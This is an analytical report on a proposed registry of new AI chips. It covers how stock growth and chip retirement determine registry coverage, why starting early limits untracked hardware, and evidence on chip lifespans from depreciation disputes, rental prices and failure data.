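# Starting an AI chip registry early: how growth and replacement of chips decide what it covers

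## What a registry of new AI chips would record and why its start date matters

An AI chip registry is a proposed record of the processors that train and run AI systems, including who owns them and where they are. Several plans for governing AI rely on such a record, because a government must find the hardware before it can restrict or stop development of the most capable systems. The simplest version covers only new chips. From a chosen date, makers or sellers register each chip they put on the market, and nobody searches for chips already in use. The registry starts empty and covers a larger share of chips as owners add new ones and retire old ones. Its usefulness years later depends on how fast owners do both and on how many chips already existed when it opened.

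### AI chips and how to count them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-center processor built for the large volumes of parallel arithmetic that AI requires. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon has a series called Trainium. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that Nvidia's H100 was priced at $34,000 on release in 2022 and that a single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. The term excludes gaming cards and laptop processors, even though people can run small AI models on them.

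Training frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, takes many of these chips at once. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, and a single chip would need thousands of years to do the arithmetic, so developers split the work across many. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calculated that a training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year if every chip ran at full speed throughout. Finishing in three months would take four times as many, and more in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the requirement at 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs for training a frontier model and only a few for running a copy of it afterwards. Proposals for a halt concentrate on training because it needs so many more chips.

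Chips differ so much in power that a plain count misleads. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, a unit of computing power equal to one H100. The database Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* computes it from the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second at its peak:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips and their computing power can grow at noticeably different rates within months. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of TPUs by Google's partner Broadcom rose by about 65% in number between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. H100-equivalents are based on chips' stated specifications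 and ignore differences in memory and in the links between chips. On a measure that includes those differences, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power alone grew 2.6 times. For some work, H100-equivalents therefore probably overstate the capacity of older chips relative to newer ones.

The stock is all the AI chips in existence and usable at a given date. Sales are what buyers add to it over a quarter or a year. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. Put together, those figures imply about 5 million at the start of the year and 10 million new ones. Two thirds of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 was then less than a year old, and a registry that opened on the first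 day of that year could have held all of it. (The 15 million is strictly a total of shipments. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, though it expects the correction to be small because so much of the total is recent.)

### What an entry holds

A fabrication plant, most likely one owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC, produces a wafer, which other facilities cut into chips and package. In Shavit's design, if any wafers or chips go missing along the way, the last holder is responsible. When a finished chip reaches its first owner, the registry links the chip's unique identifier to the owner's name. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds the chip's location and requires the owner and location to be updated at every sale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also log the chip's declared use and full ownership history. The last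 event recorded is the chip's retirement or destruction.

To check registry entries, Shavit proposes that inspectors pick chips at random from the registry and read their serial numbers, which would confirm that the owners still have the chips and have not secretly resold them. The authorities would investigate if an owner reported losing a large number of chips at once.

The first entry is the easiest to record because so few companies design and make the chips. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips. Convergence Analysis, a research organization, found in 2024 that Nvidia and AMD held more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so a US rule on registration at manufacture would need the cooperation of two or three companies. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. The chips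 also come with numbers already on them, and Avital Balwit wrote in the magazine Asterisk in 2023 that manufacturers' tags are relatively hard to remove.

Keeping the registry accurate as chips change owners is harder than registering them at manufacture. The United States requires American firms to report transfers of certain goods, such as defense articles, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making one foreign company report a sale to another. The only way it could identify to do so was to drastically extend the US rules that cover foreign-made products and threaten to cut offenders off from American supply. A registry built on Nvidia and TSMC would also miss Huawei, whose chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up roughly 6% of the 2025 total in Epoch AI's figures.

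### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, wanted to give governments that agree to limit AI training a way to verify each other's compliance. He proposed that chips log traces of their work and that inspectors check a sample of the chips. Sampling works only if inspectors have a complete list of chips, which his "chip owner directory" would provide. He estimated that with 10 million chips in the world, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. That would take about 230 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The 10 million figure represented a future stock, more than five times that of 2022. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million chips.

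He acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips had been sold before any such scheme existed, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to locate them. He expected these chips to matter less as newer ones outclassed them, but until then they would set a minimum size below which training runs could not be reliably detected. He also wrote that the sooner hardware features were introduced, the more chips they would apply to. The case for an early registry largely extends that point to registration.

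Later in 2023, Balwit, who worked at Anthropic and wrote in a personal capacity, presented Shavit's framework to general readers and made the registry its first step, to establish who owns the chips. Learning what the chips are computing and whether they stay in countries that enforce the rules would build on that. She pointed to existing registries for nuclear material, company shares and cars, and left open whether a government agency, an international body or an industry association should run the one for chips.

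In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues proposed an international registry in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* to track the flow and stock of new cutting-edge chips. They were more concerned than Balwit about identifiers, and called it an open question how to add a physical one cheaply without damaging the chip. The two positions are compatible if only dishonest owners make a tamper-proof mark necessary and a serial number is enough for the rest.

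Convergence Analysis then examined registration as US policy in *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*. By then the main argument for registration was that it would help enforce export controls against China, with later AI rules as a second benefit. The group thought an executive order more likely than a law because Congress was gridlocked, and warned that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which would run the scheme, lacked the money for it. The same year, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a non-proliferation agreement for chips whose first phase would be a registry tracking them from fabrication to destruction. He thought reports from six companies would be enough as a minimum: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

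Papers have continued to discuss the idea since. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates a registry as highly feasible and estimates that it would take less than a year to set up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens it to the accounting that nuclear inspectors do for fissile material. Some authors now put a different purpose first, as in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which is subtitled "Building the Pause Button".

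### Why the record has to come before the halt

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes a halt in which governments would ban training runs above a set size, move all large clusters of AI chips into data centers that inspectors can monitor, and track new chips to ensure they go only to such data centers. These measures would work only on chips that governments can find.

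A government that waits to count chips until it decides on a halt gives owners time to hide them. A company has little reason to conceal an ordinary purchase from a registry before a halt is in prospect. Once a halt looks likely, chips become valuable because they are unrecorded, and Barnett expects that some states would stockpile them. States must also convince their rivals that they are hiding nothing, which is difficult without records from before the dispute began. Smuggling shows how large the gaps in records can already be. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

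A high coverage percentage can be a poor guide for this purpose. Coverage is the share of the stock in the registry, and the untracked remainder is the usable chips from before the start date that never entered it. At 95% coverage of 15 million H100-equivalents, the remainder is 750,000, about the size of the world's largest AI data center in May 2026, which Epoch AI puts at 760,000. This comparison overstates the danger because chips scattered among hundreds of owners are much less useful than chips in one building, though Barnett warns that methods for training across distant sites are improving. He also cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Unless a halt also slows that research, old chips can become more dangerous even as they fall further behind new ones.

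### The argument for an early start

The case for opening a new-chip registry soon has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Owners replace AI chips within a few years. The working life of the Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, tests this, along with the dispute over how quickly companies should write such chips off in their accounts.
2. A registry of new chips therefore comes to cover most of the stock, without a search for the old ones. Sales figures test how quickly that would happen for start dates in 2023, 2027 and 2028. The US Chip Security Act tests it for a rule confined to exported chips, and a proposal for built-in verification hardware tests it for chips that need a new design first. A draft treaty on superintelligence tests whether governments can really do without the search, since it provides for a census, a one-time count of existing chips.
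3. Every year of delay adds chips that were never registered. The gap between the 2027 and 2028 start dates measures the cost of one such year, and the census bears on whether governments could make it good afterwards.
4. Governments should therefore start early.

"Replace" in the first premise can mean that a chip leaves frontier training or that it leaves the stock altogether. Belfield argues that AI chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is out of date within years or even months, which is roughly right for a company competing at the frontier. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. But Epoch AI also notes in the same overview that chips remain in wide use after they leave frontier training, and a chip that has moved to a second owner or to lighter work is still part of the stock.

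The first premise also supports the second less strongly than it seems to. Epoch AI points out that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever, because sales have grown so fast. Coverage can therefore rise while every old chip keeps running. Sales growth does not reduce the absolute size of the untracked stock, which shrinks only when those chips wear out, their owners scrap them, or somebody finds and registers them. The formula for coverage therefore needs both the growth of the stock and the fraction of old chips that survive.

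## How to calculate the share of chips a registry covers

A registry's coverage changes constantly as owners add new chips and retire old ones, but a short formula can follow it.

### The formula

Suppose a registry opens when the world has K usable AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, and that it records none of them. The stock grows by a factor g each year, so after T years it is K × g^T, where g^T is g multiplied by itself T times. Of the chips that existed at the start, a fraction s is still usable. Those s × K chips are the untracked remainder. Every other chip in the stock is new, and if a share p of the new ones is in the registry, then

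coverage = p × (K × g^T − s × K) ÷ (K × g^T) = p × (1 − s ÷ g^T)

If a stock of 10 million chips triples in a year while 5% of the old chips fail, the new stock of 30 million consists of 9.5 million old chips and 20.5 million new ones. If sellers registered 90% of the new chips, the registry holds 18.45 million, so its coverage is 61.5%. K cancels out of the formula, so a registry that opens on a stock of 1 million chips reaches the same percentage as one that opens on 100 million, but the second leaves a hundred times as many chips unregistered.

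Coverage can never exceed p. The term s ÷ g^T shrinks towards zero as the stock grows and old chips are scrapped, but it cannot go below zero, so the bracket cannot exceed 1. A registry that registers 90% of new chips will cover only 90% of the stock even after the last old chip is scrapped. Sellers may not register a chip, for example, because the rule applies only to exports or because they are smugglers.

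These missed new chips also increase in number as the stock grows, while the old ones can only decrease. If p is 95% and the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, unregistered new chips outnumber the surviving old ones after about two and a half years. From then on, a government would gain more by closing the gaps in registration than by looking for old chips. The examples below set p at 100% to isolate the effect of the start date.

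The factor g is the growth of the stock, which is easy to confuse with growth in sales. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed computing power was 2.7 times that of 2024. More recently, it found that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the growth of the stock moves towards that rate. If the stock was one unit at the start of 2025, it was three at the end, so buyers added two. If they add 2.5 times as much in 2026, or five units, the stock reaches eight and g for that year is 2.7. If sales then stay flat at five units a year, the stock still grows by a factor of 1.6 in the next year and 1.4 in the year after. So if sales stopped growing, the rise in a registry's coverage would slow only gradually.

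When g varies from year to year, g^T becomes the current stock divided by the stock at the start. In this example the stock grew eightfold over two years, so a registry that opened at the beginning of 2025 would cover 1 − 1/8, or 88%, of the stock even if no old chip had failed.

### A stock of constant size

The simplest case is a stock that does not grow, so that g is 1. Suppose every chip lasts exactly five years and the ages are evenly spread, with a fifth of the chips in each year of life. Each year owners scrap the oldest fifth and buy the same number of new chips. After T years the surviving fraction is 1 − T/5, and coverage is T/5: 20% after one year, 40% after two and 100% after five. Coverage rises only because new chips replace retired ones, so if chips lasted ten years, the registry would take twice as long to reach any given coverage.

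Cars are similar to this case, and US data show how slowly a rule for new cars reaches the cars on the road. Regulators required electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, on light vehicles manufactured from September 2011 (Webb, 2025, *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*). Twelve years later, in 2023, the feature was standard or optional on 80% of registered vehicles, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024). The institute expected that share to reach 95% in 2034. It expected the share for rear cameras, which have been required on new vehicles since May 2018, to reach 76% in 2028.

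These figures overstate the rule's effect, because manufacturers had offered stability control since the 1995 model year. AAAM's *Electronic Stability System* (2010), an automotive medicine association's position statement last revised in 2026, reports that 29% of light vehicles of the 2006 model year had it. The average American passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council, which would imply a life of about 26 years if ages were evenly spread. By the constant-stock formula, a feature that started from nothing, as a registry does, would have reached 12/26 of the cars, or 46%, in twelve years.

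According to the AAAM statement, there is unlikely ever to be a push to retrofit old cars, so the remaining gap will close only as owners scrap them. A government can, however, add an old chip to a register without altering it, provided it can find the chip. Chips differ from cars far more in growth. The Highway Loss Data Institute assumes that new-vehicle registrations will rise by 0.7% a year.

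### A growing stock in which nothing retires

Now suppose the opposite: the stock grows and no chip ever fails. Then s is 1, and coverage is 1 − 1 ÷ g^T.

| Yearly growth of the stock (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| 2.3 | 57% | 81% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 70% |

The top row uses Epoch AI's estimate for chips from all major designers since 2022. The middle row uses an older Epoch AI estimate, which covers only Nvidia's chips since 2019 and accounts for failed chips. The bottom row shows roughly how the stock would change if sales stopped growing.

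All the gain in this table comes from new chips diluting the old ones. After two years of 3.3-fold annual growth, there are almost eleven times as many chips as at the start, so the old ones make up about an eleventh of the total, even though all of them are still running. Epoch AI used the same reasoning to decide whether second-hand chips could distort its Nvidia estimate. If a GPU spends three years in its first data center and the stock grows 2.3-fold a year, resold chips can be at most about 1 ÷ 2.3³, or a twelfth, of the total.

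Turned round, the formula gives the time a registry needs to reach a chosen coverage c:

T = ln(1 ÷ (1 − c)) ÷ ln(g)

At an annual growth factor of 3.3, a registry covers 80% of chips in about 16 months and 95% in two and a half years. At 2.3, it takes just under two years to cover 80% and a little over three and a half to cover 95%. By comparison, it took twelve years, including the head start, for 80% of American cars to have stability control.

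### Why the old chips are slow to disappear

Chips also retire, but when the stock is growing fast, retirement hardly speeds up the rise in the share of chips the registry covers, because most chips are young.

Suppose again that every chip lasts exactly L years, and that purchases have been growing by a factor g each year for at least that long. For every chip bought today, owners bought 1/g chips a year ago and 1/g² two years ago. Adding up all purchases of the last L years gives a stock proportional to 1 − g^−L, where g^−L means 1 ÷ g^L. T years after the registry opens, the only old chips still running are those that were younger than L − T at the start, and they are proportional to 1 − g^−(L−T). The surviving fraction is one divided by the other:

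s = (1 − g^−(L−T)) ÷ (1 − g^−L)

With a five-year life this gives the following shares of the old chips still in use:

| Yearly growth (g) | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 99% | 97% | 91% | 70% | 0% |
| 2.3 | 98% | 93% | 82% | 57% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 92% | 81% | 64% | 38% | 0% |
| 1 (constant stock) | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

At a growth factor of 3.3, about 70% of the chips in existence at any time are less than a year old. These chips have more than four years of life left, so about 70% of the chips that existed when the registry started still remain four years later. They all reach the end of their lives in the following year.

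Putting this expression for s back into the coverage formula, with p at 100%, makes most of it cancel:

coverage = (1 − g^−T) ÷ (1 − g^−L)

The numerator is the share of chips a registry would cover if chips never failed, and the denominator corrects for retirement. At a growth factor of 3.3 and a five-year life, the denominator is 0.997, so retirement adds only about 0.2 percentage points to coverage in the first two years. Even if chips lasted only three years at that growth factor, coverage after one year would be 72% instead of 70%. The correction becomes important at a growth factor of 1.5, where a five-year life raises coverage after three years from 70% to 81%. As g approaches 1, the expression approaches T/L, the result for a constant stock of chips.

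So while the stock grows fast, a government can predict the percentage well without knowing how long chips last. Epoch AI's Nvidia estimate also changes little with the assumed chip life. When Epoch AI replaced its assumed mean life of five years with three and nine years, growth remained 2.3-fold a year, and total computing power was 3 × 10²¹ and 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, respectively. But the amount of untracked hardware a few years from now depends almost entirely on how long chips last.

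The sudden drop to zero after five years results from assuming that every chip lasts equally long. Epoch AI assumed that chip lifespans vary around a five-year mean with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. With that spread and a growth factor of 3.3, 91% of the old chips remain in use after two years, 56% after four, about a third after five and about 4% after seven. A registry's untracked chips would therefore go out of use gradually over several years, and a government could not name a date on which they were all gone.

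### Share and amount

Old chips' share of the stock can fall much further than their total computing power, as happened with Nvidia's Volta generation, which dates from 2017. In Epoch AI's data, Volta chips made up 96% of Nvidia's installed computing power at the beginning of 2020 and 2% at the end of 2024. Their total computing power peaked at 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 2021 and 2022, and was still 8.1 × 10¹⁹, nearly three quarters of the peak, at the end of 2024. The true figure may be lower because, as Epoch AI says, clusters that go offline are harder to track than new ones, but no plausible correction would make the total fall nearly as much as the share.

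Which of the two should worry a government depends on what it is trying to prevent. A secret project that has to keep pace with frontier AI needs a reasonable share of the world's computing power, so dilution makes it harder. A project that needs a fixed amount, such as enough to train a model of a kind that already exists, is unaffected when other people buy more chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025) were thinking of a fixed amount when they listed stockpiles of older, legally bought chips, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, among the ways around a scheme that governs only new ones.

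### What a year of delay costs

Each year of delay in opening a registry multiplies the number of untracked chips at the start by g, because the stock grows by that factor and none of it is registered. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) makes the point qualitatively for protective hardware, stating that the longer it takes to arrive, the larger the pool of chips without it. By the formula, each year of delay leaves 50% more untracked chips at a growth factor of 1.5 and 230% more at 3.3.

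If the stock is 10 million H100-equivalents today and grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, it reaches 359 million in three years. A registry that opens today leaves 10 million untracked, and one that opens in a year leaves 33 million. If every chip lasts exactly five years, the early start leaves 9.1 million untracked chips still running three years from today, or 2.5% of the stock, compared with 32 million, or 9%, for the late start.

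The share at that date is 3.5 times as large with the late start, a little more than g. The small excess arises because the late registry's old chips have had a year less in which to wear out. While retirement is negligible, multiplying by g is a good approximation. It fails near the end of the chips' lives. Five years from today the early registry has no untracked chips left, whereas the late one still has 23 million, all of them bought during the year of delay. (By then the stock would be 391 times its present size. Nobody should expect growth of 3.3 to last that long, and at slower growth the 23 million would be a larger share of a smaller total.)

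A registry that starts a year late follows the same coverage curve as the early one, exactly a year behind, and both reach 91% after two years of operation. At that point, however, the early registry has 9.7 million untracked chips and the late one has 32 million. Fast growth lets a late registry raise its percentage quickly, but it also means that each year of waiting adds more chips that no seller ever had to report. A government that watched only the coverage figure would conclude that it could wait, and would be most confident of this when waiting left the most chips untracked.

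The calculation assumes that nobody later registers chips that predate the registry. If a government could find and record those chips at little cost, starting late would reduce coverage far less.

### Number of chips and computing power

All these figures count H100-equivalents. Counting individual chips instead gives lower coverage at every date before the last old chip retires, because the new chips are more powerful than the old ones. Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016, according to Epoch AI, but each would be a single entry in a registry.

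The growth factor for the number of chips is the growth factor for computing power divided by the yearly growth in power per chip. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs at 16-bit arithmetic doubles every 1.43 years, which is a factor of 1.6 a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found the same factor for the chips in leading AI supercomputers, whose number per machine also grew 1.6-fold a year. If computing power grows by 3.3 and power per chip by 1.6, the number of chips grows by about 2.1. Without retirement, coverage then compares as follows:

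| Coverage measured by | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| Number of chips | 52% | 76% | 89% |

Measured by number of chips, the registry is behind by most of a year at first and by more than a year later. The size of the lag depends on which chips people buy, and not everyone buys the newest and fastest. Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2024 Google took delivery of about 416,000 of its small TPU v5e chips, which together had the computing power of only 83,000 H100s. Purchases like these raise the count much more than they raise computing power. The lag probably also grows in bursts. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar, a related measure, rose by only 6% a year between 2023 and mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

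The share of old chips still in use also depends on whether they are counted by number or by computing power. With a five-year life and computing power growing 3.3-fold a year, 70% of the old chips' computing power remains after four years but only 53% of their number, because the oldest chips retire first and are also the weakest. The number of chips is more useful for planning inspections in which serial numbers have to be read one at a time, while computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, is a better guide to what a hidden cluster could train.

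## How long AI chips stay in use: the Nvidia A100 and the dispute over depreciation

Nvidia released the A100 in 2020 and stopped making it in 2024. Developers no longer train the largest models on it, and a company that bought one in 2020 and depreciated it over six years has now written off its full cost. Yet cloud companies were still renting out A100s in late 2026. A chip therefore has at least four lifetimes: how long its owner takes to depreciate it, how long it is profitable to run, how long it works before breaking, and how long it is used to train frontier models. Depending on which lifetime is used, s, the surviving fraction in the coverage formula, can range from almost 0 to almost 1.

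### What company accounts assume

A company that buys $1 billion of servers pays at once but reports the cost as an expense over several years. If it assumes a life of six years, it reports about $167 million a year. If it assumes three, it reports $333 million. A longer depreciation life raises profit for now without any change in the hardware. Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, collected the lives that five large buyers give in their latest annual reports:

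| Company | Depreciation life of servers | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, but five for some servers and networking equipment | Five to six years in January 2024, then back to five for some equipment in January 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most servers to 5.5 years in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated |
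| CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs | Six years | Five to six years in January 2023 |

The survey dates from October 2026 and lists no change that took effect that year.

Amazon shortened the estimated useful life of some equipment because technology was moving faster, particularly in AI. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* put the extra depreciation in 2025 at $1.4 billion. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the company also decided to retire some servers and networking equipment early, which led to charges of about $920 million that quarter.

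On the same day, Meta instead lengthened the useful life it assumes for its servers. According to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*, the company assumed four to five years for most of its servers in 2023, five in 2024 and 5.5 in 2025. Meta expected the last increase to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. The two companies buy much the same equipment but drew opposite conclusions from the same market, so their figures are better read as judgments than as measurements.

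The figures also cover more than chips, because all five reports group GPUs with servers and networking equipment. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, notes that US accounting rules do not require companies to depreciate an asset's components separately, so a GPU can share a schedule with parts that age more slowly. Owners can also keep a fully depreciated server in its rack for as long as they want.

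### Burry's objection and the replies

Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the US housing collapse of 2008, argued in November 2025 that the large cloud companies were depreciating their hardware over too many years. Fortune (2025) reported his estimate that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, inflating profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta. According to the newsletter The Dig, he reasons that Nvidia releases new chips so quickly that hardware depreciated over five or six years has a real economic life closer to two or three.

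Meta did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, and Oracle declined to comment. When asked how long its chips last, Nvidia pointed to the resale market, where buyers use older chips for less demanding work. A year later, in November 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer, according to Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* Cooper, who analyzes company accounts for investors, was not persuaded that the useful lives are unreasonable.

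Much of this dispute is about when the money arrives. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) gives the example of an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. If 2026 contract prices hold, it will earn about $12,000 in each of the next three. Half of the six-year total arrives in the first two years, while the accounts show the same $6,667 of depreciation every year. Lenders seem to take this into account, since loans secured on GPUs typically run for three to five years.

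So Burry can be right that the companies' accounts currently overstate profits, even if the chip is still running in its sixth year. Rajgopal, who is critical of the companies' disclosures, says that old chips still working does not prove the accounting right. Even if the accounts are wrong and a chip has lost most of its value, a registry still needs to cover it, because it remains in the stock and is now cheaper for somebody else to buy.

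Burry's figure of two to three years is based on how often Nvidia releases new chips. A new release reduces what an old chip can earn, but whether the owner switches the old chip off depends on what it costs to run and what else could use its space in the data center.

### When an old chip stops paying for itself

An owner with power to spare is better off running a chip as long as the rent exceeds the running cost, because the purchase price is already spent. By Zeoli's figures, Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and in September 2026 the price was between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Running an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour, of which five cents is for electricity and most of the rest is for data center space. In August 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029, when the oldest will be nine years old.

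If rents kept falling at 18% a year and running costs stayed the same, an A100's rent would cover those costs until some time between 2031 and 2033. This estimate is uncertain because rents rise in shortages and fall in gluts. Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, but one-year contracts had fallen to $1.70 an hour by October 2025. They were back up to $2.35 in March 2026, and CoreWeave reported rising prices for A100s as well.

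The most detailed case on Burry's side is Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, by Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton. It appeared near the bottom of the market, and the price of older chips has since risen. It put December 2025 rents at $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, and argued that rents had fallen to running costs plus a small margin. But by Zeoli's cost estimate, $1.35 is more than three times what an A100 costs to run.

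Kshirsagar's argument about electricity is stronger. Many data centers cannot get more power, so an old chip is worth keeping there only if it earns more than a new one would on the same supply. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, roughly estimates that Nvidia's later B100 does about five times the work of an A100 on twice the electricity. Suppose an A100 rents for $1.30 an hour, in the middle of the 2026 range. If rents were proportional to work done, one B100 would bring in $6.50 an hour, $3.90 more than the two A100s that could run on the same power. If customers rent the chips 70% of the time, the difference is about $24,000 a year, enough to pay for a $40,000 chip in 20 months. An owner in that position should replace its A100s now, even though they are profitable.

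However, rents are not proportional to computing power. In the December 2025 figures, an A100 rented for 64% as much as an H100, though it has only about a third of the computing power. Some customers have reasons to prefer the A100. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business AWS, said newer chips gain speed by calculating less precisely, which makes them unsuitable for certain scientific work. New chips may also need different buildings and cooling, as Rajgopal points out, so an owner cannot always replace an old chip with a new one in the same place.

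Operators sometimes retire machines that still work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee switched off its Titan supercomputer in 2019 because the money and maintenance effort were more useful on its successor, Summit. Amazon's early retirements in 2024 probably had similar causes. Amazon told shareholders in its letter for 2025 that it lacked the capacity to serve all its customers. As long as that is true, it has less reason to retire equipment early again.

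These break-even points would not apply to a secret project during a halt, because it would not be comparing rents and would have trouble buying new chips. For a government worried about evasion, economic life is therefore only a lower limit on how long old chips matter.

### Interruptions and dead chips

The failure rate that critics quote most often comes from Meta's training of its language model Llama 3. The run used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. Zeoli, who retells the figures, attributes 148 of these to faulty GPUs and 72 to the high-speed memory packaged with them. That is 1.3 interruptions for every hundred GPUs in 54 days, or about 9 per hundred in a year. If each of these 220 interruptions had destroyed a chip, a fleet with the same failure rate would lose more than a third of its chips in five years.

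But Meta was counting how often the job stopped. GPUs in a large training run work in step, so one faulty chip can halt thousands of healthy ones, and the same chip may be running again shortly afterwards. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), which describes a system for speeding up this kind of recovery, cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. In another study, of 256 GPUs, a restart fixed 73%. Many of the remaining failures need only a reset or a repair, so they don't mean the chip is dead either.

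Memory faults are less serious than they sound. An A100 or H100 that detects an error it cannot correct can block off the damaged part of its memory and swap in a spare row at the next reset. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The A100s had 1,922 errors in the links between GPUs and 8,863 in the unit that manages memory addresses. They had only 34 uncorrectable errors in the memory itself, and the spare rows dealt with all of them.

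Engineers at Delta replaced six GPUs in that time, four A100s and two H100s, according to Zeoli. He gives yearly replacement rates of 0.36% for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100. With so few cases, the true rates could easily be twice as high. Delta's GPUs also ran at average utilization of 51% and 41%, so they were probably used less heavily than chips in a commercial training cluster. But even at a rate of 2% a year, 90% of chips would still work after five years.

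Cui and colleagues found that the newer H100 has uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the A100, perhaps because it has more memory. They also found that spare memory rows were not always enough to replace faulty ones. Several other components were much more reliable in the H100.

Meta's later experience is more encouraging. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory caused 22.9% of the interruptions, and faulty computation in the GPU caused 7.4%. With eight GPUs to a server, the calculation that gave 9% for Llama 3 gives about 3% a year here. Part of the improvement came from quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs. Some of those GPUs may never return to use, so a count of interruptions may miss some permanent losses, as well as include many cases where no chip was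 lost.

The most worrying figure comes from IBM. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a hardware failure rate of 2–5% a month in the company's AI clusters, with many cases requiring repair by the vendor. Over a year, that rate would affect between a fifth and nearly half of the equipment. The figure covers hardware failures in general, and repaired machines go back into use. But if the vendor replaces a GPU with a newly made one, a registered chip takes the place of an unregistered one. Frequent replacements would lower s, but lowering it much would take far more of them than Delta's engineers made.

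Older supercomputers provide the longest records. Oak Ridge ran 27,756 Nvidia V100s in Summit for five and a half years at more than 80% utilization, and Zeoli reports that 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit memory error, which the chip can detect but not correct. Titan, which ran from 2012 to 2019, did less well. Goedecke looked at the survival data for its best-cooled section, at the bottom of each cabinet, where more than 95% of GPUs still worked after three years. After six years, more than 90% still worked in that section's coolest positions, but only a little over 60% did in its warmest. GPUs higher in the cabinets fared worse. A hidden data center with poor cooling might therefore wear out its chips much faster than Amazon does.

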